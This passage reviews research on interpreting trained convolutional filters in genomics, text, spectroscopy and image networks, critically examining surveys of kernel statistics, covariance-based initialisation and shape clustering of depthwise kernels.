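Large pooling windows discard information about position, which is a serious drawback in a deep network. Koo and Ploenzke (2021), in *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*, kept the pooling unchanged and replaced the first layer's ReLU with the exponential function. In the three-letter example, ReLU makes the response to GAT 1.5 times the response to GAC (6 against 4), while the exponential makes it 7.4 times as large (403 against 55). The exponential also amplifies weak matches to the background, which later layers would struggle to remove, so the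 first layer has to suppress them.

More than 90% of the filters with exponential activations matched the planted motifs, even in networks with small pooling windows or four convolutional layers, and accuracy did not drop. On real DNA, the share of matching filters in the four-layer network was about 58% with exponential activations and about 1% with ReLU. A ReLU that rises 400 times more steeply did not help, so large outputs alone don't explain the result. The benefit seems to come from a sharp bend in the function at some distance from zero.

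Other researchers have since adopted the idea. *ExplaiNN* gives every filter its own small network with an exponential activation and sums the results in a final linear layer. This also addresses Koo and Eddy's point that a picture of a filter doesn't show how much the network relies on it. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) keeps ReLU and adds a penalty during training when different filters respond to overlapping stretches of DNA. The penalty discourages filters from learning the same motif, but two filters can still each learn half of a long one.

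### Filters for text

In a text network, each word enters as a list of numbers, its embedding, and a filter covers a few consecutive words, called an n-gram. Readers can't interpret a filter's individual weights because the numbers in an embedding have no labels. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, made the filters readable by splitting each filter's response into one score per word, just as a DNA filter's score splits into one weight per letter. They studied one-layer networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. Each filter covered two to four words, and the network kept only the filter's highest response in the text.

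For a three-word filter in a network trained on reviews of electronics, the highest-scoring phrase in the data was "poorly designed junk", with word scores of 5.47, 0.97 and 0.87. Using the trained parameters alone to pick the highest-scoring word in the vocabulary for each position gives "poorly displaying landfill", which scores 10.28 instead of 7.31 but which nobody writes. Across the filters of this network, the best real phrases scored about 30% less than the best possible ones. Training never penalised the odd words because they hardly ever occur next to other high-scoring words. Here, reading the weights alone describes the filter's arithmetic correctly but misleads about what the filter does with real text.

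To find which responses matter, Jacovi and colleagues then set a threshold for each filter, the lowest value above which the network's prediction matched the class associated with the filter at least 75% of the time. On short film reviews, setting all values below the thresholds to zero removed about 44% of them and slightly raised accuracy. Removing 99.99% of one filter's values did no harm, so the network evidently did not use that filter.

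They grouped the n-grams that passed the threshold by the pattern of their word scores. One filter, trained on Yelp reviews, had two groups. The larger, with 83% of the n-grams, contained phrases such as "was super intriguing" and "am so grateful", where the last word contributed the most. The other 17% began with "go wrong", and those two words contributed the most. Although "go wrong" sounds negative, it nearly always follows "can't" or "won't" in these reviews. The best phrases in the two groups scored almost the same (10.01 and 9.90), but words in different positions produced the scores.

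Jacovi and colleagues conclude that filters often detect several distinct families of phrases, much like polysemantic channels in image networks. But both families of phrases in their example signal a satisfied customer, so the filter may have a single meaning for the classifier, even though it takes two descriptions to cover the phrases it detects.

Negative scores also carry information. "Is extremely useful" scored 9.5 on one filter, whereas "is not useful" scored only 2.86, because "not" contributed −3.4 in the middle position. Someone who lists only the words that raise a filter's score would overlook its response to negation.

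### Filters for near-infrared spectra

A near-infrared spectrum records how strongly a sample, such as a mango, absorbs light at hundreds of neighbouring wavelengths. The curve often shifts or tilts for reasons unrelated to the sample's chemistry, so chemists usually smooth it or take its slope or curvature before fitting a model. Each of these steps applies a small fixed kernel to the spectrum. The kernel (−1, 0, 1) measures slope and removes a constant shift, while (1, −2, 1) measures curvature and also removes a steady tilt.

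According to a review by Passos (2026), *Convolutional Neural Networks in Vis-NIR Chemometrics*, several studies report that first-layer filters trained on raw spectra come to resemble these slope or smoothing kernels. It is natural for a network to learn such filters, since the same disturbances interfere with its predictions. But Passos calls the resemblance suggestive but not sufficient, and recommends removing the filters to see whether predictions get worse and comparing filters across training runs.

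Any kernel of three weights is a mixture of smoothing (1, 1, 1), slope and curvature. For example, the slope part accounts for 93% of the squared length of the arbitrary kernel (0.9, −0.2, −0.6). A random kernel this small will therefore often look like a derivative, so this finding also needs a comparison with random kernels.

If the filters replaced the chemists' corrections, applying those corrections first should make no difference. Passos cites work on mangoes in which preprocessing seemed unnecessary on data like the training set but became critical when the season changed. He also argues that training a network only to predict chemistry is unlikely to teach it some corrections, such as those for scattered light.

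In spectra too, the known answers are less secure than in DNA. Sugar in fruit absorbs so weakly that its signal nearly disappears in a broad water absorption band near 970 nanometres, and a network may estimate sugar from small changes in the shape of that band. Temperature also changes the band, so a filter that responds to its slope is chemically plausible whether the network has learned to detect sugar or temperature. Passos finds that evidence about mechanism is rare in this field because many researchers stop their analysis once a filter's shape or a saliency map looks plausible. He proposes a stricter test in which researchers state before training which flanks of the water band should matter and how much removing them should reduce accuracy.

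## Statistical surveys of trained kernels

The filters discussed so far came from single networks or small groups of networks. A survey collects kernels from hundreds of networks to find which shapes are common and whether they differ between networks with different purposes. For *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) extracted 1,464,797,156 kernels of size 3×3 from 21,436 layers in 647 networks. The networks covered 11 tasks, such as classification, depth estimation and image generation, and 71 training datasets. More than half of the networks (355) were ImageNet classifiers.

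Because the survey includes only 3×3 kernels, it leaves out the first layers of AlexNet (11×11) and of the standard ResNets (7×7), where the striped filters appear. A 3×3 kernel has little room for stripes, with only nine weights, and most of the surveyed kernels come from deeper layers, where the inputs are learned channels.

Networks also contribute very unequal numbers of kernels. In the paper's list of models, one small mobile network supplies 224 kernels and one very wide classifier supplies 46 million. Thirteen large networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks trained to withstand altered images, account for about 27% of the database. Statistics over all the kernels therefore describe these large networks much better than a typical one.

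### From kernels to distributions

To compare shapes, Gavrikov and Keuper first divide each kernel by its largest absolute weight. The edge kernel from the first section and a copy ten times as strong then become identical. Each kernel is now a row of nine numbers, and n kernels form an n×9 matrix. Principal component analysis subtracts the average row and finds nine perpendicular patterns, ordered by how much the kernels vary along each. Any kernel f can then be written as

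$$f=\bar f+\sum_{i=1}^{9}c_i\,v_i$$

where f̄ is the average kernel, the v are the nine patterns (the principal components), and the coefficient c measures how much of each pattern the kernel contains. Nine patterns can reproduce any 3×3 kernel exactly, so this step loses nothing. The analysis also gives each pattern's share of the total variance, written a below. Note that the subtraction removes the average kernel of the whole collection and leaves each kernel's own mean in place, unlike the centring described earlier.

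*The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (2025) expressed every 3×3 kernel in two ImageNet classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet-50, as a weighted sum of nine fixed patterns of increasing frequency. Random starting weights spread their energy (squared size) evenly over the nine. After training, most of the energy was in simple patterns: the constant pattern, which blurs, and the gradient patterns, which measure slopes much like the edge kernel does.

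The last step compares two groups of kernels, for example those from medical networks and those from all others. For each component, Gavrikov and Keuper sort each group's coefficients into a histogram with 70 bins. With P and Q as the two groups' histograms, the difference between the groups is

$$D=\sum_i a_i\sum_x\big(P_i(x)-Q_i(x)\big)\log\frac{P_i(x)}{Q_i(x)}$$

The inner sum is a symmetric form of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is 0 for identical histograms. With two bins and natural logarithms, it is 0.04 between a 50/50 and a 60/40 split, and 0.88 between a 50/50 and a 90/10 split. The weights a make the components with the most variance count the most.

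D is calculated one component at a time, so it may not reflect how the components combine. For example, say the first component is a left-to-right slope and the second a top-to-bottom slope. In one network, half of the kernels have coefficients (1, 1) and half have (−1, −1). In another, half have (1, −1) and half have (−1, 1). The networks have no kernels in common and detect edges along opposite diagonals, but D is 0 because in both networks each coefficient is 1 in half of the kernels and −1 in the other half.

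### Sparsity and entropy

Two further measures describe a single layer, using the weights at their original scale. The sparsity S is the share of kernels whose nine weights are all close to zero. In *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (2022), Gavrikov and Keuper count a kernel as sparse if its largest weight is at most 1% of the largest weight in the layer.

The entropy H measures how evenly the layer's kernels vary along the nine components:

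$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{9}a_i\log_{10}a_i$$

H is 0 when one component has all the variance and log₁₀ 9 ≈ 0.95 when all nine have equal shares. A more intuitive figure is 10 to the power of H, the number of equally strong components that would give the same H.

Random kernels have no preferred pattern, so a large layer with an entropy H near 0.95 probably never trained properly. But in a small layer, random kernels can look structured by chance. Gavrikov and Keuper generated 1,000 random layers at each of many sizes and fitted a curve to the lowest entropies. The curve puts the lowest H for random layers at about 0.72 with 16 kernels and 0.90 with 64, which makes H hard to interpret in narrow depthwise layers.

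H averaged 0.69 across the database, equivalent to about five equally strong components. It fell from 0.75 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones, or from 5.6 components to 3.2. Sparsity averaged 0.12 but varied widely between layers. In 56.5% of the layers, fewer than 1% of the kernels were sparse, while in 9.9% of the layers, more than half were. Average sparsity was highest in the last fifth of the networks' depth.

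Gavrikov and Keuper describe layers with high sparsity, very low entropy or random-looking kernels as degenerate. They found it hard to set general cutoffs for the first two and recommend choosing them case by case. They also treat kernels of similar shape as redundant, which seems too strong. In an ordinary layer, each kernel reads a different input channel or feeds a different output channel. Take the extreme case in which every kernel is a scaled copy of one shape K, with the scale s depending on the input channel i and the output channel j. Writing ∗ for sliding a kernel over a channel, output j before bias and ReLU is

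$$\sum_i s_{ji}\,(K*x_i)=K*\Big(\sum_i s_{ji}\,x_i\Big)$$

This is a pointwise convolution followed by one fixed 3×3 kernel. The layer has no spatial variety and an H of 0, but it can still combine channels in as many ways as any pointwise layer.

### Differences between networks

Networks that are too large for their task can develop degenerate layers. Gavrikov and Keuper studied this by training many architectures on small images. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 reached 94.8% accuracy, while ResNet-152, with 4.5 times as many 3×3 kernels, reached 93.5%. These oversized networks had more sparse kernels than ImageNet classifiers, and some of their deep layers had an entropy near 0. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with as many images but 100 classes. Since the oversized networks still classified well, degenerate layers are better evidence of spare capacity than of poor performance.

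Networks trained for different tasks had similar distributions of kernel shapes. The clearest exceptions were GAN discriminators, which learn to tell real images from generated ones. Their kernels looked almost random. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that by the end of successful training the discriminator can no longer tell real and generated images apart, though they don't test this explanation in the survey. Their preliminary survey of 391 networks, *An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters* (2022), had reported larger differences between tasks. Super-resolution, the task of sharpening images, was a strong outlier there, but only one network represented it, and adding a few more networks can evidently change the conclusions about a whole task.

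Filters also differed little on average between types of training image, and negligibly within one family of architectures, such as the ResNets. The further apart two layers were in depth, the more their filters differed. Classifiers differed most from one another in their first and last layers. This goes against the common view that early layers are much the same in all networks, although that view is based largely on the big first-layer filters that the survey leaves out.

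Gavrikov and Keuper conclude from the similarity of filters across image types that networks can be pre-trained on almost any large and varied set of images before they learn their final task. This is plausible, but the survey compares weights and doesn't measure how well a network performs after such a transfer.

*Does Medical Imaging learn different Convolution Filters?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) traced an apparent difference in medical kernels to one architecture. The coefficient histograms of medical networks had sharp spikes, which suggested that these networks had learned clusters of special kernels. The spikes came from CompNet, a design for outlining the brain in scans. Some of its layers had kernels with nearly binary weights, and its many convolutions gave it a large share of the medical kernels. Other medical networks resembled networks of the same architecture trained on cars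 or everyday photographs. However, this comparison included few networks, and the same architecture trained on seismic images learned strikingly different kernels.

Gavrikov and Keuper acknowledge that the sample in their original survey is uneven. ImageNet classifiers dominate it, some tasks occur with only one type of image, and the category "plants" consists of a single network. They attribute most of the differences between groups to degenerate layers. However, they found no clear correlation between the share of degenerate layers in a group and its average difference from other groups, which they attributed to the lack of well-founded cutoffs for degeneracy. Degenerate layers fit as an explanation for the medical networks, but the general claim remains unproven.

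#### Repeating the training

The shape distribution of one architecture is highly reproducible. When Gavrikov and Keuper trained ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 several times from different random starting weights, D between the runs stayed below 0.00053. For MobileNetV2 it stayed below 0.026. They suspect that the skip connections in ResNets, which add a block's input to its output, make training more consistent. But MobileNetV2 has skip connections too, and a simpler explanation is that chance could account for much of its larger figure. The small-image ResNet-9 has 729,280 kernels of size 3×3 and MobileNetV2 has only 7,232, so MobileNetV2's histograms are much noisier. Even if two sets of n kernels came from the same distribution, their 70-bin histograms would differ by roughly 2 × 69/n, which is 0.0002 for ResNet-9 and 0.019 for MobileNetV2.

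In snapshots of ResNet-9 taken during training, all nine coefficients start with bell-shaped distributions. The spread along the leading components then stays about the same, while the spread along the minor ones shrinks. In this network, training seems to have worked mainly by removing the less useful patterns from the kernels.

### Kernels in adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training adds to the training data images with tiny changes chosen to make the network misclassify them. In the main survey, ImageNet networks trained this way had almost no sparse kernels in their deeper layers and higher entropy throughout. The follow-up study by Gavrikov and Keuper compared 71 such networks, containing 615,863,744 kernels, to normally trained networks of the same architectures.

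The nine components were much the same in the normal and adversarially trained networks. The first component accounted for 67% of the variance in the normal networks, while adversarial training spread the variance more evenly. The divergence between the two groups was 0.55 on CIFAR-10, 0.16 on CIFAR-100 and 0.01 on ImageNet. Adversarial training may matter less on harder datasets, but the ImageNet networks were also smaller, with an average of 2 million 3×3 kernels against about 9 million in the others. They may have had less spare capacity for adversarial training to use.

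The most interesting difference was in the first layer of the CIFAR networks. Almost all the adversarially trained networks had many filters there that compute a weighted sum of the colour channels and do hardly any spatial filtering. Gavrikov and Keuper suggested that these filters, together with ReLU, work as thresholds. For instance, with a single central weight of 1 and a bias of −0.1, input values of 0.03 and 0.07 both become 0, so a small disturbance in a dark region disappears. To check this reading of the weights against activations, they ran one network on an image with and without a disturbance and found that such filters removed the disturbance from parts of the image.

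Varied kernels alone don't make a network robust. Normally trained ImageNet networks had very few sparse kernels and high entropy, yet they were not robust.

### The covariance of depthwise kernels

Larger kernels can hold more spatial structure. Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022), in *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, studied depthwise kernels in ConvNeXt and in ConvMixer, a network that alternates depthwise and pointwise convolutions. They computed a separate covariance matrix for each layer instead of pooling networks. For 9×9 kernels, this is an 81×81 table with one entry for every pair of positions. An entry is positive if the two weights tend to be above or below their averages together, and negative if one tends to be above its average when the other is below.

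They displayed the matrix as blocks, one for each position in the kernel. Each block shows how the weight at that position varies with all 81 weights. Many blocks had a positive bump that moves with the block's position and a negative area that stays at the centre of the kernel. The bump means that neighbouring weights are similar, so the kernels are smooth. The variation was concentrated near the centre in early layers and spread outwards with depth.

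Trockman and colleagues turned these observations into a formula. Let p and q be two positions measured from the centre of the kernel. Apart from a wrap-around at the borders, their formula amounts to

$$\Sigma(p,q)=\tfrac12\Big[\big(g(p)+g(q)\big)\,g(p-q)-g(p)\,g(q)\Big],\qquad g(u)=e^{-\lVert u\rVert^2/(2\sigma)}$$

The factor g(p−q) is the moving bump, and the subtracted product is the fixed negative part. With σ = 1, the weights one step right of the centre and diagonally below it have a correlation of 0.52, while those one step left and one step right have a correlation of −0.24. Weights on opposite sides therefore tend to have opposite signs, as in an edge detector. (These figures precede a small correction that turns the table into a valid covariance matrix.) σ grows with depth. In one setting for CIFAR-10, it rises from 0.08 in the first layer, where a typical kernel is little more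 than a central weight, to 1.90 in the last.

#### Starting other networks from the covariance

To test whether the measured covariance generalizes to other networks, Trockman and colleagues drew random kernels from a Gaussian distribution with that covariance and used them as the starting weights of a new ConvMixer. On CIFAR-10, this generally gave higher accuracy than the usual starting weights, which are drawn independently. The gain was largest for big kernels and short training.

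The source network could differ from the new network in depth, width or kernel size. For kernels larger than 3×3, a 256-channel network did better with a 32-channel source than with a 256-channel source. Thirty-two kernels can vary in at most 31 of the 81 independent directions possible for a 9×9 kernel, so the new kernels were random mixtures of a fairly small set of shapes. For a 32-layer network, the best source had eight layers, and the covariances for the layers in between were interpolated.

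The formula worked even better than the measured covariances, and it needs no trained network. On ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Tiny from 75.99% to 77.11% after 50 passes through the data. After 150 passes the gain was only 0.07 points (79.74% to 79.81%), which suggests that ordinary training reaches equally good kernels given enough time. With the same settings, the accuracy of the smaller ConvNeXt-Atto fell from 69.96% to 68.06%. The formula also worked poorly for 3×3 kernels, so it may not describe the kernels in CNN Filter DB. It helped more when the kernels stayed frozen at their random values during training.

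A Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the trained kernels still leaves out part of their structure. Covariance describes how pairs of weights vary together on average, so it can be the same whether the kernels form distinct shape clusters or blend smoothly into each other.

### Which channels a kernel connects

All these statistics also omit which input and output channels each kernel connects. For example, one first-layer filter might apply the edge kernel to the red channel and have only zeros for blue, while another does the reverse. The first detects edges in red light and the second in blue, but a survey records the same kernels for both. Deeper in the network, the input channels might respond to fur and to wheels, and the same swap would then change which objects the filter helps to recognise. Rearranging a layer's kernels in any way leaves its S, its H and its contribution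 to D unchanged. A few rearrangements only rename channels, but nearly all the others change what the layer computes.

*On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) provides evidence that this missing information is more important. The principal spatial patterns of VGG networks were very similar in all layers from the second onwards and across training datasets. Training on ImageNet with random labels gave the same patterns, slightly distorted. With random labels, a network can memorise images but can't learn what a dog or a car looks like in general. The paper concludes that most learning takes place in how the channels are combined.

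A coarser survey shows that a distribution of weights may reveal little about performance. In *Model-invariant weight distribution descriptors for visual exploration of neural networks en masse*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) divided the weights of each of 13,000 small networks into 32 consecutive stretches and made a histogram of the values in each stretch. A simple classifier could predict training settings, such as the activation function and the type of starting weights, much better from these histograms than from other summaries of the weights. Yet two networks trained on MNIST digits had very similar histograms, although one classified 99.0% of the test images correctly and the other 19.6%.

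## Clustering depthwise kernels by shape

The covariance of a layer's kernels does not show whether they form a few distinct groups or vary smoothly from one shape to another. Researchers try to find out by clustering the kernels by shape alone, whereas other methods group channels by how strongly they connect. Most of this research covers depthwise layers, where each kernel is a complete filter for one channel.

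### From kernels to groups

The procedure first flattens each kernel into a list of its weights, so a 7×7 kernel becomes 49 numbers. It then centres the list by subtracting the mean from every entry, and normalises it by dividing every entry by the list's Euclidean length. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle θ between two lists. The squared distance between two normalised lists is 2 − 2cos θ, so the closest lists also have the highest cosine. An algorithm groups similar lists, and a researcher looks at each group and names it.

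Four kernels with three weights each are enough to see how this works:

| Kernel | Mean | After centring | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 1) | 1.33 | (−0.33, 0.67, −0.33) | (−0.41, 0.82, −0.41) |
| (3, 5, 3) | 3.67 | (−0.67, 1.33, −0.67) | (−0.41, 0.82, −0.41) |
| (−1, 0, 1) | 0 | (−1, 0, 1) | (−0.71, 0, 0.71) |
| (1, 0, −1) | 0 | (1, 0, −1) | (0.71, 0, −0.71) |

The kernels (1, 2, 1) and (3, 5, 3) become identical, with a cosine of 1. The two edge kernels become exact opposites, with a cosine of −1, and each has a cosine of 0 with the other pair. A clustering algorithm would therefore find three groups. Whether the two edge kernels belong in separate groups depends on the architecture, since a pointwise layer directly after the depthwise one can compensate for a change of sign by negating its own weights for that channel.

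### What centring and normalising remove

The kernel (−1, 2, −1) already has a mean of 0, and normalising it gives (−0.41, 0.82, −0.41), the same result as for (1, 2, 1). But the two kernels do very different things. On a row of pixels that alternates between 0 and 1, (1, 2, 1) acts as a blur and gives 2 everywhere, so the stripes vanish. (−1, 2, −1) gives 2 on the bright pixels and −2 on the dark ones, which makes the stripes stronger. On a uniform row of 5s, the first gives 20 and the second gives 0. Even the identity kernel (0, 1, 0), which copies its input, becomes (−0.41, 0.82, −0.41) after its mean is subtracted and it is normalised.

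Centring the kernel (1, 2, 1) removes its mean, which accounts for 89% of its squared length. This changes the output by an amount that depends on the brightness of the patch, so no bias can compensate for it. The next layer could compensate only if another channel carried the sum of the patch, and usually none does, because a depthwise layer has just one kernel per input channel.

Lindeberg and colleagues met this problem when they fitted formulas to the eight "master key" kernels. According to *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, these eight shapes account for most learned depthwise kernels after scaling and adding a constant. The search that produced them forced each kernel's weights to sum to zero. Two of the kernels looked like a Gaussian blur and a sharpening kernel, whose weights should sum to 1, so Lindeberg and colleagues added a constant back to each of those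 two, choosing the value that made the kernel as compact as possible. This choice is sensible but still an assumption, because a centred kernel no longer contains its original mean.

Real networks contain the kernels that centring would merge. In *Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) examined uncentred depthwise kernels from MobileNets, EfficientNets and similar networks. They saw mostly blurs in the last layers and in layers that reduce the resolution. Many kernels in the middle layers were close to the identity kernel, with one large weight at the centre. Others resembled standard edge detectors, including the Laplacian, a two-dimensional relative of (−1, 2, −1). After centring, the blurs, the near-identity kernels and some of the Laplacians would look much the same.

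Normalising kernels to length one can also produce misleading clusters, because it makes a near-zero kernel count as much as any other, even if its shape is little more than leftover noise. Zhang and colleagues found that almost half of the kernels in two early layers of MobileNetV3 Large were practically zero.

### Difference of Gaussians and the retina

A difference of Gaussians is a narrow bump minus a wider one. Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Echos*, write it as

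$$D(x,y)=\frac{A_c}{\gamma^2}\,e^{-(x^2+y^2)/(2\gamma^2\sigma^2)}-A_s\,e^{-(x^2+y^2)/(2\sigma^2)}$$

Here σ is the width of the wide bump, and γ, a number below 1, is the ratio of the narrow width to the wide one. The constants A are nearly equal, and they make the positive and negative weights cancel. For a k×k kernel, Babaiee and colleagues set

$$\sigma\approx\frac{k}{4}\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma^2}{-\ln\gamma}}$$

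which puts the change of sign at a distance of about γk/2 from the centre. With k = 7 and γ = 0.5, that is 1.75 pixels, and the middle row, scaled to a peak of 1, is

−0.09, −0.09, 0.43, 1.00, 0.43, −0.09, −0.09.

This kernel responds to a bright spot on a darker background and gives 0 on a uniform patch. With all signs reversed, it responds to a dark spot.

Neuroscientists have used this function since the 1960s to model ganglion cells, the neurons that carry signals out of the retina. An on-centre cell fires more when light hits the centre of the region it responds to, and less when light hits the surrounding ring. An off-centre cell does the opposite.

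Babaiee and colleagues looked for this arrangement in depthwise kernels from several networks trained on ImageNet. They rescaled each kernel so that its smallest weight became 0 and its largest 1, then grouped the kernels with k-means. This algorithm starts with k provisional cluster centres, assigns each kernel to the nearest one, moves each cluster centre to the average of its kernels, and repeats until the groups stop changing. With k = 3, one group contained kernels that were bright in the middle, another contained kernels that were dark in the middle, and the third contained the rest.

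Babaiee and colleagues set the algorithm to return three groups because they expected two centre-surround groups and a remainder. It would return three groups for any data, so the grouping doesn't show that the kernels fall into separate clusters. A comparison with ordinary convolutions is more informative, because the same procedure found no convincing centre-surround groups in three older image classifiers (VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201). The average of one ResNet-50 group looked like a centre with a surround, but the individual kernels did not, which is a good reason to look at members as well as averages.

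The resemblance to the retina is also weaker than it looks in the pictures. Stretching each kernel to the range from 0 to 1 turns both (1, 2, 1) and (−1, 2, −1) into (0, 1, 0), so it hides the mean just as centring does. Larger kernels have the same problem. In the 7×7 example above, the narrow Gaussian alone, once centred, has a cosine of 0.97 with the full difference of Gaussians. A centred identity kernel has a cosine of 0.99 with a difference of Gaussians whose γ is 0.3. An "on-centre" kernel may therefore be a blur or a copy, both of which respond to uniform light. Kernels deep in a network also take learned channels as input, whereas ganglion cells receive signals that come from light.

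#### Starting from retina-like kernels

Babaiee and colleagues also used differences of Gaussians as starting weights. They gave half of the kernels bright centres and half dark ones, with γ drawn at random between 0 and 0.5 because trained centres tend to be small. After training on ImageNet, Babaiee and colleagues got higher accuracy than with the usual random starting weights. The gain was largest in ConvMixer, which had 9×9 kernels, while the other two networks had 7×7 kernels:

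| Network | Gain in points | Difference-of-Gaussians start | Usual start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvMixer-512 | 2.34 | 66.34% | 64.00% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 0.57 | 76.74% | 76.17% |
| HorNet Tiny | 0.34 | 76.40% | 76.06% |

In ConvMixer, using only bright centres gave 64.78%, so most of the gain depended on having both signs. Allowing γ to range up to 1 gave 65.20%.

There was little or no gain on CIFAR-10, where trained kernels had no clear patterns. The smooth random kernels of Trockman and colleagues raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, though in different experiments. Smooth kernels with their weight concentrated near the centre may therefore help even without an exact centre-surround shape.

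### A one-number code for a million kernels

In *Unveiling the Unseen*, the same team (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024) then tried to classify the kernels left over in the third group. They collected more than a million 5×5 kernels and more than a million 7×7 kernels from networks trained on ImageNet. They left out each network's first layer, which is an ordinary convolution. After centring and normalising the kernels, they trained a separate autoencoder for each size.

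An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from the code. Babaiee and colleagues used a single number between 0 and 1 as the code, and training rewarded a high cosine similarity between the original kernel and its reconstruction. A longer code would have reproduced the kernels more accurately, but with one number they could lay out all the possible reconstructions in a row. They decoded 500 evenly spaced codes, looked at the resulting pictures, and labelled intervals of the code by hand.

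To classify the kernels, they decoded 10,000 codes and compared each original kernel with all the results. A kernel received the label of the closest result if the cosine dissimilarity was below 0.3 for 7×7 kernels or 0.2 for 5×5 kernels. They set a stricter limit for 5×5 kernels because kernels with fewer entries tend to lie closer together. The autoencoder worked poorly for 3×3 kernels, so they sorted those into ten groups with k-means. In MobileNetV3, this again gave bright centres, dark centres and shapes like edge detectors.

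The decoded kernels form a single curve through the space of shapes, and each label covers a stretch of it. A high share of classified kernels therefore means that most kernels lie near the curve, but they could be spread evenly along it, with no gaps between labels. A plot of ConvNeXt's 7×7 kernels along their first three principal components gives better evidence for gaps, since it shows several separate clouds, four of them quite clearly.

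#### The labelled shapes

The labels cover ten patterns, although the study also refers to eight main classes. The patterns include bright and dark centres, as well as the first derivatives of a difference of Gaussians, meaning its slope in the horizontal or vertical direction. These derivatives are positive on one side of the centre and negative on the other, so they detect edges. Second derivatives, which measure curvature, have a central stripe between two stripes of the opposite sign and detect lines.

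Cross-shaped kernels, with a bright or dark centre, don't fit this family. Babaiee and colleagues tried a formula that adds a vertical and a horizontal ridge:

$$e^{-x^2/(2\sigma^2)}+e^{-y^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

It gives roughly the right shape, but the real kernels have a stronger peak at the centre. The cause of the crosses is unknown.

In ConvNeXtV2 Tiny, which has 6,624 depthwise kernels, bright and dark centres were the most common kernel shapes, followed by crosses, first derivatives and second derivatives. The centres dominated the early layers. Crosses became more common with depth and made up nearly all of the main patterns in the last layer. In EfficientNet-B4, crosses were rare, and most kernels in the first depthwise layer did not fit any label.

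Some layers were unusual. In one 5×5 layer of EfficientNet-B4, many kernels had a solid bright or dark square, always in the same corner. Two new training runs from different random starting weights gave similar results, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. HorNet Tiny had hardly any recognisable kernels in its 14th layer, while the larger HorNets had no such layer. Babaiee and colleagues could not explain this.

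The line between centres and crosses may be somewhat arbitrary. The 18 versions of ConvNeXtV2 formed two groups with different proportions of the labels. When Babaiee and colleagues merged bright centres with bright crosses, and dark centres with dark crosses, the difference disappeared, and the two merged classes were about equally large in every version. Either some versions learn more crosses, or similar shapes fall on different sides of a boundary that a person chose.

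They also summed the uncentred weights of each kernel in ConvNeXtV2 Tiny. This sum is the kernel's response to a uniform patch of brightness 1, which centring had removed. The sums for first derivatives were centred on zero, as they should be for edge detectors. The crosses had much higher sums, and kernels with bright centres had higher sums than those with dark centres. A true difference of Gaussians sums to zero, so the crosses, and probably many of the bright centres, must also respond to overall brightness. "Centre-weighted" would be a more accurate description of them.

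### How close a kernel has to be

The limits of 0.3 and 0.2 sound strict, but if dissimilarity means one minus the cosine, as it usually does, they allow considerable differences. Any kernel r of length one can be split into a part along the template t and a part perpendicular to it:

$$r=\cos\theta\;t+\sin\theta\;n$$

Here n has length one and is perpendicular to t. A dissimilarity of 0.3 means a cosine of 0.7, so the kernel shares 0.7² = 49% of its squared length with the template, and the other 51% is perpendicular to it. For 5×5 kernels, the limit is a cosine of 0.8, which gives a shared part of 64%.

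Two kernels can also match the same template without resembling each other. If each has a cosine of 0.7 with the template and they deviate from it in opposite directions, the cosine between them is 2 × 0.49 − 1 = −0.02, so they are nearly perpendicular. Such pairs may be rare, since the random members of the main classes that Babaiee and colleagues show look very much alike. But when a kernel barely meets the limit for a label, the label gives little information about the kernel.

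A 7×7 kernel of pure noise would hardly ever pass, though, because its cosine with any given template is typically about 0.14 in magnitude, far below 0.7. A smooth random kernel is more likely to pass because it has fewer independent directions in which to vary. Kernels drawn from the covariance formula of Trockman and colleagues would therefore make a good comparison, since they have realistic smoothness but no built-in clusters.

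A kernel can also fail the limit because of noise, even if its underlying shape matches a template. If random noise is added to a clean template, the kernel leaves its class once the noise has slightly more squared length than the template. This may explain why only 56.64% of ConvMixer's kernels received a label, since Babaiee and colleagues noticed similar patterns beneath the noise in many of the others.

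They then started a ConvMixer with kernels shaped like differences of Gaussians, crosses and derivatives. After 50 passes through ImageNet, it reached 69.01% accuracy, compared with 66.35% from the usual starting weights, and 96.03% of its kernels received a label. The accuracy gain comes from a single run. The high share of labelled kernels is weak evidence that training favours these shapes, since the kernels had them from the start and seem to have changed little. Snapshots of training from the usual starting weights are more relevant, and they show the patterns emerging gradually, with bright centres first.

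### Do better networks have cleaner kernels?

Babaiee and colleagues report that more accurate networks generally had more kernels that fitted the labels, and they suggest a link between the patterns and a network's ability to generalise to new images. Their main table has these figures for 7×7 kernels:

| Network | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Kernels with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 Tiny | ImageNet-1k | 83.0% | 97.33% |
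| ConvNeXtV2 Tiny | ImageNet-22k | 83.9% | 98.16% |
| ConvNeXtV2 Large | ImageNet-1k | 84.3% | 90.82% |
| ConvNeXtV2 Large | ImageNet-22k | 86.6% | 96.63% |
| ConvNeXtV2 Huge | ImageNet-1k | 86.3% | 82.08% |
| ConvNeXtV2 Huge | ImageNet-22k | 88.7% | 92.41% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | ImageNet-1k | 82.1% | 95.21% |
| HorNet Tiny | ImageNet-1k | 82.8% | 80.71% |
| MogaNet Small | ImageNet-1k | 83.4% | 78.87% |
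| ConvMixer-768/32 | ImageNet-1k | 80.1% | 56.64% |

(ImageNet-1k is the usual set with 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-22k is a much larger one.)

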